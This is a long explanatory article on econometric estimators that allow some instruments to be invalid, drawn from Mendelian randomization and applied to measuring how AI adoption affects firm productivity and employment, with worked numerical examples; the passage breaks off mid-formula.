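# Invalid-instrument methods from genetics and the evidence on AI, jobs and productivity

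## Why studies of AI adoption use instruments, and how an instrument fails

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is an outside influence on a choice that lets researchers estimate the choice's effects. Economists have used instruments since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly to study choices that people and firms make for themselves outside experiments. With artificial intelligence (AI), companies decide whether to buy tools and workers decide whether to use them, often for reasons related to how much they produce and earn.

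Good instruments are scarce because something that pushes firms toward AI will often change their results in other ways too. The estimate then includes those other effects as if they came from AI. Genetic epidemiologists, who use inherited genes as instruments to study the causes of disease, have the same problem on a larger scale. Over the past decade or so, they and statisticians have built estimators that can give the right answer even when some instruments are invalid. Economists could use these estimators to study how AI affects jobs and productivity, provided the assumptions behind them hold there.

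### Adopters were different to begin with

The simplest way to measure the effect of AI is to compare firms that use it with firms that don't, but the two groups may have differed before any firm adopted AI. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) links British firms' answers to a 2020 government survey of management practices with the same firms' answers in 2023, when the survey first asked about AI. The main sample has 1,292 firms and leaves out any that called AI irrelevant to their business. The firms using AI in 2023 had averaged £268,800 of output per worker in 2020, against £193,500 for the others. That 39% lead existed two years before the release of ChatGPT, and most of these firms probably held it before they used any AI.

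A few extremely productive firms pull those averages up. Once Coyle and colleagues compared firms of similar size, age, industry, region and management, productivity in 2020 no longer predicted adoption. Management did predict it, with firms in the top tenth of the 2020 management score adopting AI at rates roughly 10 percentage points above firms in the bottom tenth. Most datasets on AI contain no management score, so a researcher who can adjust only for size and industry would count the benefits of good management as benefits of AI.

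Firms that adopt AI also tend to have more money to spend. The adopters in the British sample spent about four times as much on software in 2021 as the non-adopters, and more than six times as much on advertising. In the United States, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that investment in AI staff between 2010 and 2018 grew faster at firms that were already larger and held more cash. A firm with more cash can hire AI specialists, but it can also develop new products and hire sales staff. Workers also choose whether to use AI, as the economist Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and they differ in their training and in the value of the tasks they use it for.

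The bias in a raw comparison can also make AI look worse than it is, for example if struggling firms adopt AI because they have the most to gain.

Many experiments now avoid these problems by assigning AI at random. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), put productivity gains at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. But over 70% of the experimental studies cover simple, well-defined tasks, and a trial of a writing task cannot show what happens to a company's payroll over five years. The effects look much smaller outside the trials. In February 2026, *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reported on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and the executives expected an average productivity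 gain of 1.4% over the next three. A researcher looking for an effect of one or two percent, among firms that may have differed by 39% beforehand, needs a better method than adding control variables.

### What an instrument has to do

Suppose a regional government draws towns by lottery and pays half the price of AI licenses for every firm in the winning towns. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The lottery result is the instrument. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, a review of the statistical literature, set out three conditions for it to work:

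- **Relevance.** The instrument changes adoption. Firms in winning towns take up AI more often.
- **Independence.** The instrument shares no hidden cause with the outcome. A lottery secures this. Officials who picked the towns with the liveliest businesses would break it.
- **Exclusion.** The instrument affects the outcome only through adoption. This is the exclusion restriction, and a lottery does nothing to secure it.

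Researchers can check relevance in their data by testing whether adoption changed with the instrument. They cannot directly check independence or exclusion, because both concern influences that nobody has measured, so they usually defend them by argument.

A year later the towns look like this:

| | Losing towns | Winning towns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
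| Growth in output per worker | 2% | 3% | 1 point |

The difference in adoption, 0.25, is the first stage. The 1-point difference in growth is the reduced form, meaning the effect of the instrument on the outcome by all routes. If the subsidy affected growth only by getting firms to adopt AI, the extra growth must have come from the quarter of firms that it moved to adopt, and those firms must have gained an average of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 points. This result, the reduced form divided by the first stage, is the ratio estimate.

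Provided the subsidy discouraged no firm from adopting AI, the 4-point ratio estimate is the average gain for firms that adopted because of the subsidy, which economists call compliers. Of every 100 firms in a winning town, 25 were compliers, 20 would have adopted AI anyway, and 55 did not adopt it despite the subsidy. The estimate does not measure the effect of AI on the 20, which may have the most profitable uses for it, or on the 55. Two valid instruments can therefore give different estimates if they lead different firms to adopt.

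*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) does this calculation with real firms. It sorts them into five groups by the share of their payroll that, before November 2022, went to occupations whose work generative AI can perform. For each pair of neighboring groups, it divides the difference in productivity changes by the difference in adoption rates. The result is the average gain of the firms that adopted because of their higher exposure. The paper describes the exclusion restriction as a strong assumption here, since a payroll full of office occupations could affect productivity through channels other than AI. It reports the ratio only where adoption clearly rises from one group to the next.

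### The size of the error

Write Z for the instrument, D for adoption and Y for the outcome. Kang and colleagues use a linear model with two equations:

D = γZ + error

Y = βD + πZ + error

Here β is the effect of adoption on the outcome and γ is the first stage. The direct effect, π, is the instrument's influence on the outcome other than through adoption. It also absorbs any hidden cause that the instrument and the outcome share, so a nonzero π can reflect a failure of exclusion, independence or both. A valid instrument has π = 0.

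Putting the first equation into the second gives the reduced form, written Γ:

Γ = βγ + π

Dividing by γ gives the ratio estimate:

Γ/γ = β + π/γ

An invalid instrument's ratio estimate is wrong by π/γ. In the lottery example, if every firm in a winning town also got a free visit from a business adviser, who improved its invoicing and so added half a point to its growth, π would be 0.5. If the true effect of AI is 2 points, the reduced form would be 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, as in the table, and the ratio estimate would be 1 / 0.25 = 4, twice the true effect. If the visits had instead reduced growth by half a point, the reduced form and the estimated effect of AI would both have been zero.

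Suppose the subsidy were less popular and raised adoption only from 20% to 25%, while the adviser still added half a point. The reduced form would be 2 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the ratio estimate would be 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 points, six times the true effect. The direct effect is unchanged, but dividing by the smaller first stage multiplies it by 20 instead of 4. A larger sample would not help, because π/γ contains no sampling noise. More firms would only make the estimate of 12 more precise.

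Economists call an instrument weak if its first stage is small, and a weak instrument can give unreliable estimates even when it is valid. The ratio's denominator is itself an estimate, and when it is near zero, small sampling errors can change the ratio a lot. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a "divide-by-zero" problem. The usual measure of strength is the first-stage F-statistic, which compares the size of the first stage with the noise in measuring it. The old rule of thumb is that F should be above 10. More recent work raises the threshold to 104.7 for a study that has one instrument and applies the ordinary 5% significance test without adjustment, though other econometricians think that test is usually reliable in such a study if its errors are independent. Neither threshold has anything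 to do with π, so an instrument with a very strong first stage can still be invalid.

Lal and colleagues also produced the best evidence that the π/γ error is common in practice. They replicated 67 political science articles containing 70 instrument designs. In 68 of the 70, the instrument estimate was larger than the estimate from an ordinary regression, and in 24 it was at least five times as large. This is odd, because researchers generally use an instrument when they fear that the ordinary estimate is too high. Among studies with observational instruments, the inflation was greatest where the first stage was weakest, but this relationship almost disappeared among studies whose instrument came from an experiment. Lal and colleagues note that differences in who the compliers are, errors in measuring the treatment, and journals' preference for large effects could each explain some of the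 inflation. But a direct effect divided by a small first stage would produce the whole pattern, including its near absence from experiments, where direct effects are easier to rule out.

*AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025) studies Japanese companies and uses the characteristics of their executives as instruments for AI adoption. Among firms whose chief executive is under 45, 47% use AI, compared with 12% where the chief executive is over 65. The instrument estimate is that AI raises total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital) by 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the ordinary regression estimate. The paper infers that less productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, which is possible. But a younger chief executive may also open an online shop, drop a failing product line or borrow to expand, and any of these would give the instrument a positive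 direct effect on productivity and inflate the estimate. The gap between the estimates fits both explanations, which imply very different effects of AI.

### Genes as instruments

Epidemiologists cannot assign people to be overweight for thirty years, so they too look for instruments. Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants as instruments. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene by chance, and the review *Physical activity, fitness, sedentary behaviour, and brain health* likens this to a randomized trial in which one group is "exposed" to a variant and the other serves as controls. Some variants make people slightly heavier. If people who carry them also have higher blood pressure, weight probably raises blood pressure, as long as the three conditions hold. Relevance is easy to establish with enough data. Independence is also plausible, because nothing that happens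 after conception can change a person's genes, although differences in ancestry and a tendency to marry similar people can undermine it.

Exclusion is the weak point because genes commonly have several functions. Geneticists call the effect of one variant on several traits pleiotropy. *Use of Mendelian Randomization to assess the causal status of modifiable exposures* gives the example of acid reflux and a scarring disease of the lungs. Suppose the variants used as instruments for reflux also affect body weight. If weight damages the lungs only through reflux, the pleiotropy is vertical and the estimate is still valid. If weight also damages the lungs by another route, the pleiotropy is horizontal. The variants then have a direct effect on the lungs, so the instruments are invalid and π in the notation above is not zero.

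Geneticists face this problem with many instruments at once because of how they find them. Sometimes they can rely on known biology. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the review *Mendelian Randomisation* notes that researchers can use variants in the gene that codes for it. More often they scan the whole genome in hundreds of thousands of people and keep every variant with a statistically secure link to the trait. For a trait like body weight, the scan can return dozens of variants, and nobody knows everything that most of them do. *Inferring the Direction of a Causal Link and Estimating Its Effect* (2020) draws on earlier work to conclude that horizontal pleiotropy is "the rule rather than the exception". *Statistical inference in two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization using robust adjusted profile score* (2018) cites an older hypothesis, from the geneticists Ronald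 Fisher and Sewall Wright, that every mutation can affect essentially every trait. Many of the variants are also weak instruments because each shifts the trait only a little, and *GENIUS-MAWII* (2021) notes that weak instruments are extremely sensitive to small violations of exclusion and independence. In the formula, many values of π are probably not zero and many values of γ are close to zero. Geneticists could not realistically defend each variant by argument, as economists defend their instruments, so they turned to statistical methods that allow for bad instruments.

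Economic instruments have their own form of pleiotropy, since they can be linked to the outcome by routes other than the one being studied. Babina and colleagues needed an instrument for firms' investment in AI staff. They used each firm's prior hiring from universities that were strong in AI research before 2010, well before most companies took an interest. Firms that already hired from these universities later found it easier to recruit people with AI skills. But as Babina and colleagues recognized, a university with a strong AI group probably has a strong computer science department as well, and its other graduates may help the firm grow through ordinary software. Highly ranked universities may also attract better firms, which would grow anyway.

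To address this, Babina and colleagues control for each firm's links to universities strong in computer science and to the top ten universities. With all controls in place, the first-stage F-statistic is between 18 and 20, above the old threshold of 10 but far below the newer one of 104.7. The instrument estimates are about 50% larger than the ordinary ones, though the difference is not statistically significant. Babina and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from errors in measuring AI investment, or from firms with poorer growth prospects investing more in AI. A remaining direct effect of the instrument on the outcome could also produce this gap.

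Geography is the other parallel. Economists often use hills and lakes as instruments because they predate any firm and so seem independent of business conditions. Gallen and Raymond's *Broken Instruments* (2021) catalogued about 960 instrument papers from leading economics journals and found elevation and bodies of water used as instruments for housing supply, racial segregation, dam siting and broadband access. Each of these papers assumes that terrain affects the outcome only through the channel it studies, and the other papers are evidence against that assumption. Terrain could easily become an instrument for AI adoption too, because rough terrain makes fast connections expensive, and 93% of the AI users in the British survey also used cloud computing, which depends on a good connection. But terrain that slows broadband also restricts building and raises rents, and those affect wages and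 hiring whether or not anyone uses AI. Weather instruments have a similar problem, and Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction for them.

Controlling for the other channels can help, as in the university study, but Gallen and Raymond show that it can also make a valid instrument invalid. Suppose terrain affects segregation, and some unmeasured feature of a city affects both segregation and employment. Comparing only cities with equal segregation then creates a correlation between terrain and that unmeasured feature, so terrain is no longer a valid instrument. Babina and colleagues run less risk of this because their university controls describe firms as they were in 2010, not the instrument's later effects on them.

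### More unknowns than equations

One doubtful instrument cannot settle the matter, so researchers may look for a second. In the lottery example, a trade association might also hold AI training days in some towns, raising adoption by 10 points and growth by 0.2 points. The ratio estimate is then 0.2 ÷ 0.10 = 2, against 4 for the subsidy. If AI has the same effect on every firm, at least one of the instruments must be invalid, but we can't tell which from the estimates. The effect of AI could be 2 points, with the subsidy directly adding 0.5 points to growth. It could be 4, with working time lost to the training days reducing growth by 0.2 points. It could also be 3, with both instruments invalid and direct effects of 0.25 for the subsidy and −0.1 for the training days. All three explanations fit the data perfectly. Matching ratios would have been only mildly reassuring, because two instruments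 with the same flaw also agree.

The general case is no better. With p instruments there are p equations,

Γⱼ = βγⱼ + πⱼ, for j = 1, …, p,

and the data supply every Γⱼ and every γⱼ. The unknowns are the p direct effects and β itself, which makes p + 1. For any value of β at all, a researcher can set each πⱼ to Γⱼ − βγⱼ and satisfy every equation. Each additional instrument brings one more equation and one more unknown, so the count never closes. To illustrate the methods in their review, Kang and colleagues estimate the effect of body mass index on blood pressure with ten genetic variants and 292,757 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The ten variants together have a first-stage F-statistic of 146.1, so weakness is not the issue. They still give ten equations and eleven unknowns.

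Every method must therefore assume something about the direct effects. The textbook method assumes they are all zero. The estimators from genetics make weaker assumptions. Some assume that more than half of the instruments are valid (the majority rule), some that the valid ones form the largest group sharing one ratio estimate (the plurality rule), and others that the direct effects, however many there are, are unrelated to the strength of the first stages. A study with a single instrument, such as the one built on universities, has one equation and two unknowns, and the majority rule then amounts to assuming that the instrument is valid.

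## Estimators that need most instruments, or the largest group, to be valid

If more than half of the instruments are valid, researchers can recover the effect of adoption without knowing which ones are valid. Fewer can sometimes be enough, as long as the invalid instruments do not all bias the estimate in the same way. Several estimators use these ideas, and they can give quite different estimates from the same data.

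To compare them, consider nine invented public programs that each led some firms to adopt AI. Suppose adoption raises a firm's output per worker by 20%, a true effect of 0.20. Programs 1 to 4 only encouraged AI adoption. Programs 5 to 7 also paid for sales software, in the same proportion to AI each time, and the software raised output too. Program 8 also provided a little business advice. Program 9 led few firms to adopt AI but included a generous grant for machinery.

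| Program | First stage (γ) | Direct effect (π) | Reduced form (Γ) | Ratio estimate (Γ/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

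Researchers would see every column except the direct effects. We assume for now that the sample is large enough to make noise negligible and that the programs are uncorrelated with one another.

The usual way to combine instruments is to regress the reduced forms on the first stages, with the line forced through the origin. With equal weights, the slope is Σγⱼ Γⱼ ÷ Σγⱼ² = 0.119 ÷ 0.325 = 0.37, almost twice the true effect. Geneticists give more weight to precisely measured variants. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2016) puts the breakdown level of this weighted version at 0%, because one invalid instrument is enough to bias it at any sample size.

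### The majority rule and the plurality rule

Kang and colleagues prove that the majority rule (more than half of the instruments valid) is enough to determine β, the effect of adoption. Suppose two effect sizes, β and β′, both fit the data, and each implies that more than half of the instruments have no direct effect. These two sets of instruments must share at least one member. With nine instruments, for example, each set has at least five, so they must overlap. For a shared instrument j, Γⱼ = βγⱼ = β′γⱼ. Since γⱼ is not zero, β and β′ must be equal. The direct effect of each instrument j is then Γⱼ − βγⱼ.

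The proof relies on adoption having the same effect whichever instrument causes it. If compliers in some valid programs gain more from adoption than compliers in others, the number of matching ratios no longer shows how many instruments are valid.

Only four of the nine programs in the table are valid, so the majority rule fails. The weaker plurality rule requires only that the valid instruments form the largest group sharing the same ratio estimate. The table has four programs at 0.20, three at 0.50, and one each at 0.30 and 1.00, so the plurality rule holds and the estimate is 0.20. Whenever the majority rule holds, the plurality rule holds too, because there are too few invalid instruments to form a larger group.

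Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding*, prove that the plurality rule is sufficient and necessary for identifying the causal effect. Without program 4, three programs would give an estimate of 0.20 and three would give 0.50, and the data could not show which group was right.

Even with program 4 in the list, the choice of 0.20 over 0.50 comes from the assumption. The first stages and reduced forms in the table would be exactly the same if the true effect were 0.50, programs 5 to 7 were valid, and programs 1 to 4 had direct effects of −0.03, −0.045, −0.06 and −0.075. A researcher who prefers 0.20 is assuming that four programs are less likely than three to share a flaw.

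That assumption is reasonable when each instrument fails for its own reason. According to the 2023 *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, these methods should work better against problems that affect only some genetic variants, such as pleiotropy, than against problems that affect all of them, such as differences in ancestry. Programs 5 to 7 share an error because they used the same package. If two more programs had used that package, the largest group would have been the wrong one.

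Kang and colleagues also note that an instrument's validity depends on which other instruments are included. Suppose program 3 has no direct effect but ran mostly in towns that also had program 9, the machinery grant. Used alone, program 3 would be invalid because its estimate would include the grant's benefits. Adding program 9 as another candidate lets the regression separate the two, so program 3 becomes valid.

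### The median and the weighted median

The median of the ratio estimates approaches the true effect in large samples as long as fewer than half of the instruments are invalid. If more than half of the estimates are correct, the middle one must be correct too. The estimator's breakdown level is therefore 50%. The econometrician Chirok Han proposed it in 2008.

The table's nine ratios, in order, are 0.20 four times, 0.30, 0.50 three times, and 1.00. The median is 0.30, which belongs to program 8, an invalid instrument. The valid programs are one short of a majority, so the median is off by half of the true effect. It is still closer to the true effect than the pooled estimate is, and it doesn't change if the largest ratio grows. If program 9's ratio were 100 instead of 1, the median would stay at 0.30 and the pooled estimate would rise above 3.

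The median can also be biased in a modest sample, even when the majority rule holds. Bowden and colleagues give an example with ten variants, six valid and four invalid, where noise scatters the valid ratios around the truth and all four invalid ratios are too high. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth ratios, but without the invalid variants it would be the lower average of the third and fourth. The bias disappears only as the valid ratios converge on the truth.

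The simple median gives imprecise ratios as much weight as precise ones. Bowden and colleagues therefore propose a weighted median, with each ratio's weight proportional to γⱼ² ÷ σⱼ², where σⱼ is the standard error of the reduced form. They sort the ratios, add up the weights, and place each ratio at the midpoint of its share of the total weight. The estimate is the value at the 50% mark, interpolated linearly between the ratios on either side.

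If the reduced forms in the table are equally precise, the valid programs have 41.5% of the weight. Program 8 comes next and brings the total to 53.8%, so the 50% mark falls slightly past the midpoint of its share. The formula then gives an estimate between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on how the researcher orders the three programs tied at 0.50.

The weighted median requires valid instruments to carry more than half of the weight, whereas the simple median requires more than half of the instruments to be valid. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* calls these subtly different assumptions and says there is no clear reason to consider either more plausible. The two medians can give different estimates. If program 9 had no direct effect, five of the nine programs would be valid and the simple median would be 0.20, the right answer. But program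 9 is weak, and the five valid programs would have only 45% of the weight, so the weighted median would stay close to 0.30.

Bowden and colleagues also propose a version that gives outliers less weight. If the gap between a ratio and the pooled estimate has a p-value q below 0.05, it multiplies that ratio's weight by 20q. This works when the pooled estimate is roughly right. In the table, with reduced-form standard errors of 0.008, the penalty removes almost all of program 9's weight. It also removes almost all the weight of program 4, the strongest valid instrument, because its ratio of 0.20 is far from the pooled estimate of 0.37.

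Some outside evidence supports the weighted median. Bowden and colleagues used 185 genetic variants to study cholesterol and heart disease. With the pooled method, both LDL ("bad") and HDL ("good") cholesterol appeared to affect the risk of disease. With the weighted median, only LDL did, which agrees with the experimental evidence on HDL.

### The Lasso

A different approach estimates the effect of adoption and all of the direct effects at once, with a penalty on direct effects. This is the idea behind sisVIVE ("some invalid, some valid instrumental variables estimator"), which Kang and other colleagues proposed in 2016. It uses the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. For uncorrelated instruments on the same scale, sisVIVE chooses β and the πⱼ to minimize

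½ Σ(Γⱼ − βγⱼ − πⱼ)² + λ Σ|πⱼ|

The first sum is small when the estimates fit the data, and the second is small when the direct effects are small in total. The parameter λ sets the balance between them, and researchers usually choose it by testing predictions on held-out data. Without the penalty, every value of β would fit the data equally well.

With a light penalty, sisVIVE in effect picks the β that requires the smallest total of absolute direct effects. At the true value, 0.20, the direct effects in the table add up to 0.28. At 0.30, programs 1 to 4 need small negative direct effects, program 8 needs none, and the total is 0.26, so sisVIVE gives 0.30. A heavier penalty moves the estimate toward the pooled 0.37, since a very large λ forces every direct effect to zero.

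Windmeijer, Farbmacher and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Use of the Lasso for Instrumental Variables Estimation* that the Lasso can fail even when more than half of the instruments are valid, if the invalid ones are relatively strong. When the first stages and direct effects are all positive, as here, it cannot reliably pick out the invalid instruments if their first stages add up to more than those of the valid ones. In the table, the first stages total 0.90 for the invalid programs and 0.70 for the valid ones. If program 9 had no direct effect and program 7 had a first stage of 0.40, five of the nine programs would be valid, but the totals would be 0.90 for the invalid programs and 0.80 for the valid ones. The median would be right, at 0.20, but sisVIVE with a light penalty would still give 0.30. This is a realistic danger with economic instruments, because a program that bundles AI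 with other benefits may well attract the most firms.

Windmeijer and colleagues fix the problem by starting from the median. They use it to estimate each instrument's direct effect, Γⱼ − γⱼ × median, and then rerun the Lasso with a separate penalty for each instrument, proportional to one over the size of that estimate. Instruments with small estimated direct effects are penalized heavily, so the method tends to classify them as valid, while those with large estimates are penalized lightly and can be classified as invalid. Under the majority rule, this adaptive Lasso correctly identifies the valid instruments in large samples, however strong the invalid ones are.

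In the table, the adaptive Lasso starts from the median estimate of 0.30, which is wrong. At that value, program 8 has an implied direct effect of exactly zero, so its penalty is infinite and the method always treats it as valid. Programs 1 to 4 appear to have direct effects of −0.01 to −0.025, so the method classes them as invalid, and the estimate stays at 0.30. More recent Lasso methods, such as those in *LASSO-type instrumental variable selection methods with an application to Mendelian randomization* (Qasim, Månsson and Balakrishnan, 2024), address samples with many instruments that are both weak and invalid.

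### Voting with two-stage hard thresholding

Estimators based on the plurality rule have to find the largest group of instruments. A researcher with nine instruments could test all 502 subsets of two or more, but 96 instruments have about 8 × 10²⁸ such subsets, so practical methods need a shortcut.

Guo and colleagues compare instruments in pairs. Their method, two-stage hard thresholding, first drops any instrument whose first stage is too close to zero. It then takes each remaining instrument j in turn and treats its ratio estimate as the true effect. Under that assumption, every other instrument k has an implied direct effect of

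Γₖ − (Γⱼ/γⱼ) × γₖ

If this implied direct effect is close enough to zero, instrument j "votes" for instrument k. For example, if program 1's ratio of 0.20 is taken as true, program 3 has an implied direct effect of 0.04 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0, so it gets program 1's vote. Program 6 has an implied direct effect of 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.06, so it does not. Each instrument also votes for itself.

After all nine rounds, programs 1 to 4 have four votes each, programs 5 to 7 have three, and programs 8 and 9 have one. The method accepts any instrument with votes from more than half of all the instruments, counting its own vote, which here means at least five. If none qualifies, it accepts those with the most votes, here programs 1 to 4. An ordinary instrument estimate from those four gives 0.20.

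It is hard to decide what counts as close to zero. Guo and colleagues set the limit by a formula and present the absence of tuning choices as an advantage. With 10,000 firms, the formula allows an implied direct effect of up to 6.1 standard errors. A common variant, which uses the number of instruments in place of the number of firms, allows about 3.0. Liang (2022), in *Methods for Selecting Valid Instrumental Variables*, found in simulations that the larger limit can be much too generous and let in invalid instruments. In the example, if the reduced forms have standard errors of 0.008 and the estimates equal the values in the table, eight of the nine programs pass the larger limit and the resulting estimate is 0.35. Six pass the smaller limit, and the estimate is 0.24.

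Liang also points out a flaw in the voting, which counts votes without tracking which programs they came from. If program 4 is removed again, programs 1 to 3 and programs 5 to 7 each have three votes, so the method accepts all six as valid. The resulting estimate is 0.40, which neither group supports.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

The confidence interval method, which Liang developed with Frank Windmeijer and others, keeps the groups separate. It starts by putting a confidence interval around each ratio estimate, wide enough that all the intervals overlap. It then applies the Sargan test, which checks whether the ratio estimates of a set of instruments differ by more than chance would explain. If the test rejects the set, the method narrows all the intervals by the same factor until the largest overlapping set has one member fewer, and tests again. It stops at the first set that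 passes. If two sets tie for largest, it takes the one with the smaller Sargan statistic. For 96 instruments, this requires at most 4,560 tests.

Suppose the study covers 40,000 firms, each reduced form has a standard error of 0.004, and the first stages are known exactly. The estimates again equal the values in the table. The test rejects the sets of nine, eight, seven and six. The next set has five programs, 1 to 4 and 8, and program 8's ratio of 0.30 is not far from the others. The set's p-value is 0.0007, below the cutoff of about 0.009 that Liang's rule sets for this sample size, so the test rejects it. The next set is programs 1 to 4, which have identical ratios and give an estimate of 0.20. With 10,000 firms and standard errors of 0.008, the set of five has a p-value of 0.31 and passes, so the method keeps program 8 and the estimate is 0.22.

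In Liang's main application, 96 genetic variants serve as instruments for the effect of body mass index on blood pressure. A first-stage screen left 62. Hard thresholding classed too few of these as invalid, and the Sargan test rejected the sets this method chose. The confidence interval method passes this test by design. Its results were very similar to those of the adaptive Lasso, which suggests that the majority rule was not badly wrong in this case.

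The confidence interval method tends to accept weak instruments that are invalid, because their intervals are so wide that they overlap with almost all the others. Screening out weak instruments beforehand helps, but Liang warns that the screen may favor invalid ones. If an instrument is linked to a hidden cause of both adoption and output, that link can make its first stage look stronger than it is.

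### The mode

Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, look for the most common ratio estimate without classifying instruments as valid or invalid. Because noise keeps the ratios from matching exactly, the method places a small bell-shaped curve over each ratio, adds the curves, and takes the ratio at the highest point as its estimate. This works if the largest cluster comes from valid instruments. Geneticists call this condition the zero modal pleiotropy assumption, which is another form of the plurality rule.

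The researcher must choose the bandwidth, the width of each curve. With a bandwidth of 0.02, the table's ratios produce separate peaks, the highest at 0.20. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the clusters at 0.20 and 0.50 merge, and the highest point is at about 0.30, where only one program lies. *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies* recommends trying several bandwidths to see whether the estimate changes.

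Researchers can also weight each curve by the precision of its ratio. Here the weighting makes the estimate worse, because programs 5 to 7, which include the strongest instrument, have 43.1% of the weight and the valid programs have 41.5%. With a narrow bandwidth, the weighted mode is 0.50.

*Modal-based estimation via heterogeneity-penalized weighting* (Burgess, Zuber and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need for a bandwidth by averaging over subsets of the instruments. Larger subsets receive more weight, unless their ratio estimates disagree with one another. To give a correct answer, the method still needs the valid instruments to form the largest group.

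### What "oracle" means, and which rules the data can refute

In this literature, an oracle is an imaginary researcher who knows which instruments are valid. In the example, the oracle would use programs 1 to 4 as instruments and include programs 5 to 9 as control variables. The standard estimator is two-stage least squares, which predicts adoption from the instruments and then regresses the outcome on predicted adoption. A method has the oracle property if, in large samples, its estimates have the same distribution as the oracle's. Its confidence intervals are then as narrow as the oracle's, even though the researcher doesn't know which instruments are valid.

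| Estimator | What it needs | Oracle property | Estimate in the example (truth 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal weights | All instruments valid | Only if all are valid | 0.37 |
| Median | Majority valid | No | 0.30 |
| Weighted median | Majority of weight valid | No | 0.32–0.36 |
| sisVIVE, light penalty | Majority valid, and invalid instruments not too strong | No | 0.30 |
| Adaptive Lasso | Majority valid | Yes | 0.30 |
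| Hard thresholding | Largest group valid | Yes | 0.20 |
| Confidence interval method | Largest group valid | Yes | 0.20 |
| Mode, narrow bandwidth | Largest group valid | No | 0.20 |
| Weighted mode, narrow bandwidth | Group with most weight valid | No | 0.50 |

The oracle property is weaker than its name suggests. It holds only if the underlying rule is true, as the adaptive Lasso's 0.30 shows, and only if the method picks exactly the right set of instruments, which is unlikely when some direct effects are small but not zero. The median and sisVIVE have a more basic limitation. Kang and colleagues note that neither comes with a theory for building valid confidence intervals, so a researcher has an estimate but no reliable measure of its uncertainty.

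Researchers can partly test the majority rule. If it holds, and the direct effects of the invalid instruments are large compared with the noise, more than half of the ratio estimates should fall in one cluster. The largest cluster in the table has only four of the nine, so the data refute the majority rule, and a careful researcher would distrust the median and the adaptive Lasso. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence about the rule. If programs 1 to 4 had also come with the sales software, seven of the nine programs would agree on 0.50 and the rule would pass, but the median and the largest group would both give the wrong answer.

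The plurality rule is harder to refute because some group is always the largest unless there is a tie. Liang suggests treating a tie, or several sets of equal size that all pass the Sargan test, as a warning that the rule may be false. The researcher should then look at the estimate from each set. The groups may also reflect real differences in the effect of adoption.

All of these methods assume that the outcome changes linearly with adoption, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a worker has a job, poorly. *Causal Inference for Nonlinear Outcome Models with Possibly Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Li and Guo, 2022) extends the majority rule to such outcomes and includes a partial check of the rule. It applies the method to the effect of household income on home ownership in China.

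### When AI arrives with other software

Most firms that used AI in the British survey also used cloud computing. An instrument that shifts adoption of both is invalid for estimating the effect of AI alone, but it could be valid for estimating the two effects together if researchers also measure cloud adoption. Mei, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments*, work out how many valid instruments joint estimation requires.

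With one treatment, each instrument gives one ratio estimate. With two, it gives a line. Suppose that a program raises AI adoption by 0.20, raises adoption of sales software by 0.30 and raises output by 0.10. If it has no direct effect, then

0.20 × (effect of AI) + 0.30 × (effect of software) = 0.10

An AI effect of 0.50 and a software effect of zero would satisfy this, and so would 0.20 for each. This program alone cannot distinguish the two pairs. A second valid program that shifts the two technologies in different proportions gives a line that crosses the first. With many programs, the generalized plurality rule assumes that more lines pass through the true pair of effects than through any other point. With three treatments, each instrument gives a plane instead of a line, and the same reasoning applies.

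This can rescue programs that were invalid before. The numbers in the equation are those of program 6, if sales software raises output by 0.20. Suppose that programs 5 and 7 also raise software adoption by one and a half times as much as AI adoption. All three then satisfy

effect of AI + 1.5 × (effect of software) = 0.50

Programs 1 to 4 affect only AI, so they all give the same line, on which the effect of AI is 0.20 and the effect of software can take any value. The two lines cross where both effects are 0.20. Seven of the nine programs are now consistent with the right answer, and the direct effect in the first table is now treated as the effect of a second treatment.

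Having more than half of the instruments valid no longer guarantees success. Mei and colleagues give an example with five instruments, three of them valid. The three valid lines meet at the true point, but the two invalid lines happen to cross on one of the valid lines, so a false point has three lines as well. They therefore derive a generalized majority rule, under which the number of valid instruments must exceed

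(k + h − 1) ÷ 2

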